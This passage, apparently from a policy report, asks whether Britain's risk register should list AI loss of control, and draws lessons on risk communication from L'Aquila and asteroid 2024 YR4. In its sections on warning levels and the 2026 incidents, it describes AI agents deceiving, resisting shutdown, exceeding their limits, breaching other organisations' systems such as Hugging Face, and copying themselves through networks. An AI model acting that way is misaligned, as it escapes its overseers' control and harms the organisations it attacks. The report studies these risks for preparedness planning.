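The first argument for a separate entry is based on expected loss. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. A 5% chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people means 5,000 expected deaths. By comparison, a risk at the top of the fourth British band for both likelihood and deaths has a 25% chance of killing 1,000 people, which means 250 expected deaths. However, the paper offers 5% as a threshold for concern, not an estimate, and doesn't specify the period it covers. Someone who puts the chance of the same disaster at 0.01% would expect ten deaths and could reasonably rank the risk lower.

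An entry also requires a lead department to plan for the risk, and officials can test the plan in an exercise. This doesn't guarantee good preparation, as pandemics and space weather showed. In 2016 the government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans could not cope with a severe one. Karen Reddin, who took part, told the Lords committee that there was a "lack of will" to apply the lessons while the government was busy with Brexit. Officials also rehearsed a large outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS that year, and identified quarantine and protective equipment as issues to resolve.

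Britain already has something like Ord's AI unit. Lord Vallance, a minister, told Parliament in December 2024 that the science department had set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to identify, assess and prepare for AI risks. An entry in the national assessment would mainly help by involving people outside that department, especially the local forums that would have to keep hospitals and water supplies going.

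Advocates also argue that elections and markets lead governments and companies to neglect rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, about 19 out of 20 governments that prepare for it will have nothing to show voters after a five-year term. Companies, meanwhile, cannot pay out more than they own. A company worth £50 billion that caused £1 trillion of damage could pay for at most a twentieth of it, so its shareholders have little financial reason to worry about the rest.

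Risks usually get attention after the event. Ord notes that officials added volcanic ash to the national assessment in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although evidence from the 1700s had already shown the danger. An entry obliges someone to think about the risk even in years when nothing happens, though it does not change what voters reward.

Finally, a published entry lets outsiders check the government's work. In the 2017 register, officials wrote that an emerging infectious disease could kill up to 100 people. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament (2023), Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired the Lords committee, compared that figure with some 211,000 deaths from COVID-19. The previous year's classified assessment had given a higher range of 101 to 1,000 deaths.

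Publishing the register did not prevent the mistake, though, perhaps because so few people read it. The statistician David Spiegelhalter told the committee that the register received little publicity. In the same debate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), Lord Rees repeated the committee's call for an independent resilience institute that would tell Parliament whether ministers' claims were true. The institute's job would include reading an AI entry critically.

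### Weitzman's fat tails

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman took the argument from expected loss much further. He was writing about climate change, though he mentioned runaway computer systems among other possible catastrophes.

Weitzman's argument concerns the tail of a probability distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes. In a *thin* tail, such as that of human height, outcomes become rare very quickly as they get more extreme. In a *fat* tail, such as that of deaths in wars, they become rare only slowly. Weitzman showed that a forecast can have a fat tail even if the true distribution is a thin-tailed bell curve. When scientists have few observations, they don't know how widely outcomes vary, so their forecast has to allow for a much wider spread than they have seen.

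He combined this with the standard economic assumption that an extra pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. In one common version, the value of an extra pound is C^(−2), where C is consumption as a share of today's level. If a catastrophe cut consumption to a tenth, an extra pound would be worth 100 times as much as it is now. The table applies that formula to invented probabilities.

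| Consumption after the catastrophe | Chance | Value of an extra pound | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of today's | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Each outcome is ten times less likely than the one above but counts for ten times as much, so the total grows without limit as the table continues. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it means that people today should give up almost everything they have to leave slightly more for the survivors of a catastrophe. With a thin tail, the probabilities would fall faster than the values rose, and the total would be finite.

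The theorem fails as a guide to spending because no government can spend an infinite amount. Someone has to end the table by deciding how much the survival of civilisation is worth. Ending it after the second row gives a total of 11, and ending it after the third gives 111. Weitzman accepted that a limit was necessary and that the answer would depend on it. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem depends on the special assumption that the value of an extra pound rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

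The theorem also doesn't help divide a budget. AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war may all have fat tails, and the theorem would then justify spending the whole budget on any one of them. Knowing the size of a loss is also not enough to determine whether a particular measure would reduce it. Some measures carry their own risk of extreme losses. For example, a restriction on AI could delay a vaccine in a future pandemic.

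A more modest version of the argument still holds. When people know very little about a hazard, the extreme outcomes may account for most of the expected harm, so officials should study them before excluding them. That is a good reason to assess AI catastrophe and fund research on it, but it does not justify any particular prevention budget.

### Whether a register is the right place

One objection to a separate entry is that a register exists to plan responses, and nobody can respond to human extinction. RAND's assessment for the US government similarly marked response and recovery "not applicable" for AI. The objection holds for extinction but not for every loss of control. The middle category in Apollo Research's taxonomy, bounded loss of control, covers events that people can eventually stop. During such an event, officials could move patients, isolate networks and make sure shops can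 still take cash.

Prevention is also a legitimate use of a risk assessment, though British officials have treated it as secondary. Lord Harris, a witness to the Lords committee, pointed out that an ordinary risk register lists what an organisation is doing to reduce each risk, while the national register did not.

Another objection is that AI makes existing risks worse and is not a separate risk. This is roughly the government's position, since it classes AI as a chronic risk and asks the owners of acute risks to take it into account. But two of its ministers have said that AI could also create new risks. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in December 2025 that AI could worsen existing risks and bring new ones, which the country had to be prepared for. In March 2026, in an answer about preparations for loss of control, Narayan wrote that AI models could pose "novel risks" by behaving in unforeseen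 ways.

A new cause needs a new entry only if knowing the cause would change how responders act, and often it would not. But if an AI agent had copied itself through a water company's network, engineers who restored the computers from a backup could let it back in. They would need to know that an AI agent was involved, and they might need help from its developer.

Some planners would rather prepare for consequences than for causes. Oliver Letwin, a former minister, told the Lords committee that Britain needed to be able to deal with the fallout from a disaster, whatever had caused it. Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman made much the same point, arguing that very different events often have similar knock-on effects. Letwin also blamed "monomaniacal attention on pandemic flu" for some of the failures over COVID-19. Planners with a single AI scenario could make the same mistake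 if they prepared for an agent that copies itself and overlooked other dangers.

The committee largely accepted this argument but still wanted a list of risks that require specialised planning. AI seems to be one of them. General capabilities would feed people and keep them warm, but would not include a legal power to have a model shut down or a team that can tell an AI agent from a human intruder.

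The register's length is a further problem. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, complained that the 38 risks in the 2020 edition were not much of a guide to priorities, and the 2026 edition has 95. David Blagden, an academic, suggested that officials keep adding risks because they do not want to be proven wrong. If every risk that worried a group of experts got its own entry, the list would become useless. Officials could avoid lengthening the register by covering AI catastrophe in a revised cyber entry with two scenarios, or by putting it on the committee's shorter list.

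### Doubtful scores and tiny probabilities

Any likelihood score for AI catastrophe could look more exact than it is. The House of Lords Library describes the pathways to loss of control as theoretical and their likelihood and impact as uncertain. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority, which suggests that specialists have no settled method for doing so.

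The Lords committee made the same complaint about the whole matrix. It found that the estimated likelihood of some risks, especially attacks, was uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and that plotting them could create false confidence. Yet the register still includes terrorist attacks, so doubt about the numbers is a weak reason to leave AI out, though it does justify changing how officials present it.

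Officials could present it without a likelihood score. They could plot impact against vulnerability, as the committee proposed, and so show that a loss of control would do great damage and that the country is poorly protected, without claiming to know the odds. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest warning levels instead:

- Level 0: systems operate normally.
- Level 1: warning signs appear only in research or controlled tests.
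- Level 2: isolated incidents occur in real use, or several studies find the same sign.
- Level 3: several incidents in real use follow a consistent pattern.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread, with strategic concealment and measurable harm.
- Level 5: control mechanisms fail, and the harm is large and hard to contain.

The warning signs include deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. People can check these signs against events, which they can't do with a probability. But the levels describe what has already happened. If loss of control develops gradually, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think most likely, officials will see the level rise. If it is sudden, the level may go from 2 to 5 in a weekend.

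A more philosophical objection is *Pascal's mugging*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later retold the story with the mathematician Blaise Pascal as the victim. An unarmed mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer. If the wallet holds £10 and Pascal thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the man is honest, the deal has a positive expected value once the mugger promises more than £10 billion. The mugger can always promise more, so a person who relies only on expected value will hand over the wallet.

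If officials admitted risks to the register on expected loss alone, anyone, including advocates of an AI entry, could get a danger listed by describing it as bad enough. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's distrust of probability estimates for AI risk, described in the previous section, adds to this worry, because an advocate could make up the probability as well as the harm.

A minimum probability would solve much of the problem, because a mugger can't make his story more likely by promising more. In 2014 and 2016, the British minimum was 1 in 20,000 over five years. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction, about 1 in 4,000 over five years, is five times that minimum. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 over a century is about 1 in 190 over five years at a constant rate, or roughly a hundred times the minimum. These estimates are weak evidence, but they are not tiny like the probability of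 the mugger's story. The minimum is somewhat arbitrary, and a hundred risks just below it could together be serious.

The argument for an entry also doesn't depend on vast stakes. Ord's AI unit would cost about £1.3 million over five years, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a £10 billion emergency by 0.013 percentage points (1.3 million ÷ 10 billion). The mugging objection is much more serious for costly restrictions justified by trillions of future lives.

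### Hype, present harms and secrecy

In 2024 another Lords committee, the Communications and Digital Committee, criticised the government for focusing on a narrow view of AI safety. According to SCL, the committee wanted more attention to economic opportunities and near-term risks, and warned of a "real and growing" danger of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, did not want Britain to miss opportunities out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks", DIGIT reported.

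The worry is that by adding an entry to the register, officials would endorse the companies' claims about how powerful their products are. A large developer might then ask for licensing rules that its smaller rivals could not afford. Regulation does carry this danger, but an entry would not require anyone to hold a licence. Officials can write the scenario themselves and include duties that companies may dislike, such as answering the phone at any hour and handing over technical records. Not all advocates serve the companies' interests, either. ControlAI, which helped Lord Fairfax prepare his speech, campaigns for limits on developing superintelligence.

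Baroness Stowell's committee accepted that the likelihood of an existential catastrophe was not zero, but did not expect one within three years. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* records Lord Strasburger's reply that this was not very reassuring to people who hoped to live longer than three years. The committee's three-year period ends in early 2027, within the five years covered by the current register.

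An entry might also draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as fraud and unfair decisions. A later section covers experiments that test whether the public is distracted in this way. Within government, work on catastrophe and work on current harms would compete for staff, and Brexit's effect on the follow-up to Exercise Cygnus shows that one urgent task can displace another. Ministers could reduce the problem by assigning the two to different teams, but AI specialists are scarce and both teams would want the same ones.

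Another concern is that publishing a detailed scenario could show attackers which hospital systems fail first. Future AI models may also learn from whatever the government publishes, including its procedures for shutting them down. The 2021 committee agreed that some information must stay secret but thought the government kept far too much from those who needed it. Fiona Twycross, a representative of local planners, said that the government frequently asked them to plan without sharing what it knew. Officials can publish the consequences, such as two weeks without card payments, while keeping the weak points secret.

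### What the incidents of 2026 show

The agent breaches of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, have weakened critics' argument that loss of control has no precedent. Agents have exceeded their limits, entered other organisations' systems and worked together without permission, as they do in the first steps of many loss-of-control scenarios.

The later steps of a catastrophe, in which agents survive attempts to remove them and do enormous damage, still have no precedent. People stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were also trying to beat a security test, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of how agents doing office work would behave.

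We cannot tell how often large incidents will happen by counting small ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 breaches a year each cost at least $1 million. Apollo's threshold for bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, 1,400 times that $1 million minimum.

- If incidents ten times as large are ten times as rare, the expected number above the threshold is 300 ÷ 1,400, or about one every five years.
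- If incidents ten times as large are a hundred times as rare, it is 300 ÷ 1,400², or about one every 6,500 years.

The 300 breaches are consistent with both answers. An assessor would need good records of the damage each incident caused to determine which answer is right, which is a strong reason for the reporting system that the British government promised in October to look into. Even with those records, the largest disasters might have causes that never show up in small incidents.

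How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on what that person expected. Someone who thought there was a 2% chance of catastrophe, and who believes such breaches are twice as likely in a world heading for one, should now put the chance at about 4%. Someone who thinks the breaches would have happened in either case has no reason to change their estimate. But both should now agree that an escape by AI agents is a plausible emergency, which may be enough to include it as a scenario in a risk register.

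The incidents also expose a weakness in the warning levels that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues proposed in February 2026. An agent that misbehaves only in a controlled test belongs at level 1. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test but harmed a real company, so officials could argue for level 1 or for a much higher level. A government that adopted the scale would have to decide in advance how to classify such cases.

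### Four ways to list the risk

Officials could list AI catastrophe in at least four ways, and each avoids some of the objections.

| Option | What officials would write | Objections it avoids | Objections that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute scenario | A time-limited emergency, such as an agent that disables hospitals for two weeks | No possible response; Pascal's mugging | False precision; overlap with cyber entries; a longer list |
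| Chronic entry | An account of how AI is changing other risks | False precision; neglect of present harms | No emergency for planners to rehearse |
| Separate catastrophic-risk assessment | A long-term study of the very largest risks, including prevention | No possible response; a longer list | Pascal's mugging; weak links to local planning |
| Classified entry | A scenario with details of weak points | Revealing weaknesses; publicity for companies | No public scrutiny; false precision |

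An acute scenario is the easiest to plan for. The event is limited in size, so nobody has to put a value on the future of humanity. But the scenario leaves out the worst outcomes, just as the Swiss and British methods leave out extremes for other hazards. Officials would also have to explain how it differs from an ordinary cyber attack.

Britain currently lists AI as a chronic risk, which suits a gradual loss of control. But the UK Government describes the register as its main assessment of acute risks and the chronic analysis as a parallel document, so neither covers a sudden emergency caused by AI.

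The American law of 2022 is a model for a separate assessment. Governments could use such an assessment to compare AI catastrophe with nuclear war and engineered pandemics over decades, and to look for ways to prevent all three. The Lords committee also recommended grouping risks by how governments should manage them, using categories devised by the German researcher Ortwin Renn. Permanent loss of control over AI would fit his "Pandora's box" category, which is for risks whose likelihood and impact are both uncertain and whose damage would be lasting, widespread and irreversible. A separate assessment needs a minimum probability for including scenarios more than the other options do, because it is easy to invent scenarios with a tiny chance of enormous harm.

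A classified entry would let officials be frank about weak points. The unpublished scenarios that Jarvis disclosed are close to such an entry. Some scrutiny would still be possible. Members of the Lords committee read the Official-Sensitive assessment in June 2021 and checked their conclusions against it without revealing its contents. They also proposed a permanent parliamentary committee with the same access.

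Ministers can combine these options, for instance by keeping a detailed scenario secret, publishing a summary of its consequences, and leaving gradual change in the chronic analysis. They would still have to put one department in charge. In a Lords exchange published as Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a minister said that many departments were preparing for AI risks with their regulators. That leaves open which department would lead if an AI agent got into hospitals, banks and water companies on the same day.

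## Public warnings about an earthquake and an asteroid

Officials often have to speak about a possible disaster before anyone knows whether it will happen. In March 2009 Italian officials calmed the residents of L'Aquila during a long series of tremors, and six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. In January 2025 space agencies announced that an asteroid had a chance of just over 1% of hitting the Earth in 2032. They reported the figure as it climbed to about 3%, and gave the all-clear within four weeks of the first formal warning. The space agencies communicated far better than the Italian officials, partly because they had agreed on rules in advance and partly because telescope observations could soon show whether the asteroid would hit.

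### The tremors and the meeting

A swarm of small earthquakes began around L'Aquila, in central Italy, in October 2008 and became more active in January. According to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), residents felt some of the tremors, and some schools evacuated. Giampaolo Giuliani, a local laboratory technician, added to the alarm by predicting earthquakes from his measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground. At least two of his predictions were false alarms, and the commission found no evidence that he gave the authorities a valid prediction of the earthquake that followed.

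On 30 March a tremor of magnitude 4.1 shook the city. Physics World reports that Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, ordered the Major Risks Committee, the government's scientific advisers, to meet the next day. In a recorded telephone call that later became evidence in court, he told a regional official that the meeting was a "media operation" to calm people.

The experts met only briefly. They concluded that a series of small earthquakes was not "a sure precursor of a strong event". In their memo, they called a major earthquake "improbable" but did not rule one out.

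At a press conference afterwards, civil protection officials and local authorities said that minor shocks did not raise the risk of a major earthquake, according to Science on the Net. In a television interview recorded before the experts met, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, said scientists kept assuring him that the situation was favourable because the tremors were continuously discharging energy. He also advised residents to relax with a glass of wine.

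The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April. It injured at least 1,500 people, forced more than 65,000 from their homes and left about 20,000 buildings destroyed or uninhabitable.

### What the scientists knew and what the public heard

The table compares the science with the officials' statements.

| Question | What seismologists could support | What officials told the public |
|---|---|---|
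| Do small tremors make a large earthquake less likely? | No | The discharge of energy was favourable |
| Do they make one more likely? | Yes, for a short time, though the chance stays low | Minor shocks did not raise the risk |
| Could a large earthquake happen? | Improbable, but possible | Residents could relax |

The claim about energy was wrong by a wide margin. An increase of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the tremor of 30 March released well under 1% of the energy of the earthquake on 6 April. The scientists denied telling De Bernardinis that the tremors made the city safer. If their account is true, an official broadcast a scientific claim that his advisers rejected. That is a good reason to let the people who make an assessment explain it themselves.

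Earthquakes tend to cluster because one can trigger others. A swarm therefore temporarily raises the chance of a large earthquake, but the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting found that the chance usually stays below 1% per day even when it has risen many times over. Residents needed to hear both that the danger had risen and that a large earthquake was still unlikely. For example, if a swarm raises the chance of a destructive earthquake from 1 in 100,000 per day to 1 in 1,000, the danger is a hundred times greater than usual, but there is still a 99.9% chance that no destructive earthquake will happen the next day.

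The experts' sentence about a "sure precursor" was true, but it did not help residents much, because people could reasonably decide to sleep in their cars without being sure that an earthquake was coming. The experts also knew that the city was in one of the most dangerous earthquake zones in Italy, as a national hazard map had shown in 2004. That long-term danger was a reason for caution whether or not the tremors signalled a larger earthquake.

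The minutes of the meeting are weak evidence of how cautious the experts sounded, because participants wrote and signed them only after the earthquake, as a government lawyer pointed out at the trial.

It is also hard to say how many deaths the reassurance caused. Two more tremors, of magnitude 3.9 and 3.5, came in the hours before the earthquake. Some families traditionally went outdoors after a tremor, and relatives of victims testified that this time people had stayed inside because of what officials said. The indictment named 29 victims, about a tenth of the dead. Most of the others might have died whatever officials said, since the earthquake came at night and many buildings could not withstand it.

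### The trials

In October 2012 a court in L'Aquila convicted seven participants in the meeting of manslaughter, sentenced each to six years in prison and ordered them to pay €7.8 million in compensation. Prosecutors had accused them of assessing the risk poorly and giving "inexact, incomplete and contradictory information", not of failing to predict an earthquake. Many scientists abroad saw the case as an attack on their profession, and about 5,200 had signed a petition in support of the defendants before the verdict.

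In 2014 an appeal court cleared the six other defendants and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, confirmed the acquittals on 20 November 2015, according to INGV, the national institute of geophysics and volcanology. De Bernardinis's conviction stood. Physics Today's *Italian official who managed earthquake risk study to stand trial* (2015) reported that Bertolaso had also been ordered to stand trial. A court acquitted him in 2016.

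In the end, the courts punished only the official who had gone on television. They were judging criminal guilt, and a scientist can be innocent of manslaughter and still have communicated badly. In *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, Imperiale and Vanclay studied the trial documents and put more of the blame on Italy's system for governing disaster risk, which they concluded was inadequate.

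### The international commission's advice

The Civil Protection Department appointed the international commission soon after the earthquake. The commission's ten members distinguished a *prediction*, which is a statement that an earthquake will or will not happen in a given place and period, from a *forecast*, which gives the probability that one will. They knew of no reliable way to make short-term predictions, so they recommended that officials publish forecasts.

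They wanted the department to do this continuously, even when the risk was low. Residents would then learn how much the figures normally vary and could compare any rumour with an official figure. At L'Aquila, Giuliani had made his predictions in the absence of regular official forecasts, a gap that officials noticed only once people were frightened. The commission also recommended an independent panel of experts to interpret forecasts and evaluate predictions such as Giuliani's.

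Another recommendation was to decide in advance what officials would do at each level of probability. A precaution is worth taking if the chance of disaster is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. With invented figures for a city of 70,000, and each life valued at €5 million:

- Evacuating everyone for a day costs €7 million and would save 250 lives, worth €1.25 billion. It is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.56%.
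- Helping people in the weakest houses to sleep elsewhere costs €200,000 and would save 100 lives, worth €500 million. It is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.04%.

If the chance of a destructive earthquake is 1 in 1,000, the city should help people leave the weakest houses but should not evacuate everyone. Officials in L'Aquila acted as if they could only raise the alarm or calm people down, although cheap precautions were also available.

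The commission is more authoritative on seismology than on the officials' conduct, because Bertolaso appointed it and he and Mauro Dolce, a defendant in the trial, instructed it. Its advice was also largely untested, since none of the six countries it surveyed had a complete national system for short-term forecasts. Italy later reorganised the Major Risks Committee and clarified its responsibilities, according to Scienza in rete.

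### Why the asteroid's odds rose and then fell

A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. Astronomers estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. Its orbit would bring it back near the Earth on 22 December 2032. The table gives the chance of an impact on that date, using figures from NASA and from *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA's planetary defence office.

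| Date | Chance of impact |
|---|---|
| late December 2024 | about 0.05% |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

Over these two months, astronomers learned the asteroid's path more precisely, but the path itself did not change. After a few weeks of observations, they could narrow the asteroid's position on that day in 2032 only to a long, thin band that included the Earth. The chance of impact was roughly the share of the band that the Earth covered.

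The Earth is about 13,000 km across. In a simplified example where every point in the band is equally likely:

- The band is 1,000,000 km long, and the Earth is inside it. The chance of impact is 13,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.3%.
- Better data shrink the band to 420,000 km, with the Earth still inside. The chance is 13,000 ÷ 420,000 = 3.1%.
- More data shrink the band to 130,000 km. If the Earth is now outside it, the chance is zero. If the Earth is still inside, the chance is 10%.

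When the figure is 3.1%, nobody knows which of the last two results will come next. The shorter band covers 31% of the longer one, so there is about a 31% chance that the Earth will still be inside it and a 69% chance that it will not. The figure would rise to 10% in the first case and fall to zero in the second. The weighted average is 0.31 × 10% = 3.1%, the same as before, so the rise from 1.3% to 3.1% was not a reason to expect a further rise. The figure was always more likely to fall to zero than to rise, but any rise would be large.

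In reality the middle of such a band is more likely than its ends, so the figure fell over several days instead of all at once. In *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) explain that moonlight stopped observations for about a week in mid-February. When observers resumed, the asteroid was so faint that they needed some of the world's largest telescopes, and those measurements moved the band away from Earth.

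### How the space agencies spoke

Much of the agencies' response followed rules set before the asteroid was discovered. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies that the United Nations endorses, issues a warning when an object more than 10 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of impact. *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), issued on 29 January, was its first warning outside an exercise. It gave the probability and date of a possible impact, the asteroid's size, the possible damage, the regions at risk (from the eastern Pacific to South Asia) and when to expect new information.

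The most useful part of the notice was its forecast of how the chance of impact might change. By the end of the observing season in April, it could rise to "a couple tens of percent" or, more likely, drop back below 1%. On the same day, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) told the public that such figures often rise before they fall to zero. So when the figure doubled in February, the agencies had already told the public that it might rise.

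The following week IAWN (2025) decided to issue another formal notice if the chance of impact passed 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view. Setting these conditions early made it harder to delay bad news or rush out good news. Meanwhile the agencies kept updating the percentage on their websites.

They also used the Torino scale, which grades asteroids from 0 (no hazard) to 10 by the likelihood of a collision and the damage it would do. The asteroid reached level 3, which means at least a 1% chance of local destruction. The scale helped distinguish it from the two or three asteroids that reach level 1 each year. But the scale is a poor guide to changes in the odds. Live Science's *Just the tip of the iceberg* explains that an asteroid of this size stays at level 3 until a collision is almost certain and then jumps to one of the top levels. Someone who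 followed only the scale would not have noticed that the chance of a collision had more than doubled.

NASA made few public statements early on, because it expected the odds of an impact to fall and did not want to dramatise them. One of its officials asked outside organisations to match NASA's messages and not to publish detailed maps of where the asteroid might hit. The public could still check the official odds, which matters because such requests can look like an attempt to manage the news. Three centres in the United States and Europe calculated the odds separately and posted their results online. At the peak their figures were 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%, close enough that it did not matter much which one a newspaper chose.

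ESA also advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact means a 99% chance of a miss. This sounds like De Bernardinis's reassurance at L'Aquila, but he gave people a false reason to relax, while ESA published both figures and said that it could not yet rule out an impact.

### The public's reaction

Borzych counts more than 75 news reports on the asteroid over about four weeks, and NASA's updates on X each drew hundreds of thousands of views. Some of the coverage was lurid. CBS News' *Odds of asteroid YR4 2024 hitting Earth in 2032* put the asteroid in the "city killer" category, though it also reported the falling odds.

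The all-clear seems to have reached fewer people than the warning. ESA's page counters show about 192,000 views for its web page of 29 January and about 29,000 for *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). Many people probably heard the good news elsewhere, so the real gap may be smaller.

Views measure attention, not fear or understanding. There is no good evidence on how worried people were, whether they understood why the estimated chance of impact rose, or whether the warning changed their trust in the agencies. The claim that the warning succeeded rests mostly on what the agencies did and on the lack of obvious panic. The lack of panic is weak evidence, because few people would panic over a 3% chance of an impact nearly eight years away.

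### Experiments on stating uncertainty

Officials often fear that people will trust them less if they admit to being unsure. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment, migration or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. One experiment was a replication whose design the researchers had registered in advance, and another took place on the BBC News website.

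People who were told about the uncertainty rightly saw the figures as less certain. Their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the researchers described the uncertainty in words. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes that people lose confidence in the number but not in its source. This is fair for numerical ranges but slightly too optimistic for vague verbal statements of uncertainty.

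The result held up in a larger test during the COVID-19 pandemic. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports an international experiment with 10,519 people. A numerical range slightly reduced trust in the COVID-19 figure and had no effect on trust in the source. In some cases, vague statements that uncertainty existed reduced trust in both. The two studies share lead researchers, so the replication is not fully independent.

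These experiments support publishing a range, but they tested statistics that someone could in principle count, such as the number of unemployed people, rather than the chance of a catastrophe. Readers may react differently to "between 1% and 5%" when it describes the chance of their own death, especially if the experts disagree.

People also misread words such as "very unlikely". In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 people to read sentences from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines "very unlikely" as a chance below 10% and "very likely" as one above 90%. Readers' estimates were consistently closer to 50% than the panel intended. They also varied widely, partly with readers' views on climate change. The estimates improved when the sentence included the numerical range, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)". In a study published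 in 2014, Budescu's team repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern.

The experts at L'Aquila called a major earthquake "improbable", a word that could cover anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000. In the 2025 British register, "highly unlikely" means 5–25%, so a reader who took it to mean 1% would underestimate the top of that band by a factor of 25. Officials can easily avoid most of this confusion by printing the number next to the word every time.

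### Probability neglect

Even an accurate probability may have little effect on people who are picturing the disaster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term *probability neglect* for people's tendency to react to an outcome that arouses strong emotion and pay little attention to how likely it is.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2001 paper by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid an imagined risk. The median answers were:

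| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid the higher chance of losing money as to avoid the lower one. For the shock, they would pay less than one and a half times as much, although the higher chance was 99 times the lower. By analogy, a reader imagining a ruined city may worry almost as much about a 0.3% chance of it as about a 3% chance.

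The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Another experiment in the same paper asked 40 students to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Most preferred the money when both prizes were certain, but most preferred the kiss when the chance of getting either was 1%. In 2018 Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many countries, put this choice to about 7,000 people and did not find the effect. The project did not repeat the experiment with the shock, so that result may still hold. But the evidence does not justify assuming that the public cannot understand small probabilities, and especially not withholding them for that reason.

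If people do neglect probability, a warning should include more than the number. It helps to add a comparison, such as how often an asteroid of this size hits the Earth (every few thousand years), and to say what people should do now, even if that is nothing. Residents of L'Aquila would have benefited from advice on which buildings were weakest and where to go after a strong tremor.

### Practices that depend on a quick answer

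Frequent updates about the asteroid worked because there were always new measurements to report. At least 63 observatories and other facilities published more than 500 observations. If officials update a forecast every day without new measurements, they will either repeat the same number or report changes of opinion as though they were changes in the danger.

The advance notice that the asteroid's impact probability might rise also depended on measurement. Astronomers understood the geometry well enough to estimate how the probability might change, and in mid-January one of them calculated a 70% chance that it would pass 1%. Seismologists can't do this for an earthquake swarm because they don't know which observations would indicate that a large earthquake is coming.

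Most importantly, the agencies could promise an answer. IAWN (2025) gave it on 24 February, putting the chance of impact at 1 in 26,000 and reporting no significant threat for the next century. Officials can more easily be frank about a frightening number when they know that an all-clear is probably weeks away.

If the asteroid had faded from view while its chance of hitting the Earth was 3%, astronomers would have had to wait until 2028 for another good look. Governments would have spent three years with that number fixed, deciding whether to pay for a spacecraft to deflect an object that would probably miss. A milder version of this problem did occur, because after the danger to the Earth disappeared, the asteroid still had a 1.7% chance of hitting the Moon, and that question stayed open for another year. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin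 and colleagues, 2026) describes how the James Webb Space Telescope ruled out the lunar impact. IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026) records the result on 5 March 2026. Few people had any decision to make in the meantime, so the wait did not test public patience.

Monitoring an earthquake swarm never settles the question in that way. Instruments produce data every minute, but the daily chance of a large earthquake stays low until either one strikes or the tremors die away, and even then a large earthquake remains possible in the long run. The international commission's advice suits such a risk better than the asteroid procedure does, because regular information, agreed thresholds and cheap precautions are useful while nobody knows whether a large earthquake is coming.

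Other practices work whether or not an answer will come quickly. Officials can let scientists finish an assessment before anyone speaks on television. They can give the probability in numbers as well as words, say whether it has risen as well as whether it is high, and publish the conditions for the next announcement. For a danger that nobody can track with a telescope, such as an AI catastrophe, those conditions would have to be dates or observable events, since the estimated probability might change only because different experts gave the estimates.

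## Public warnings about AI

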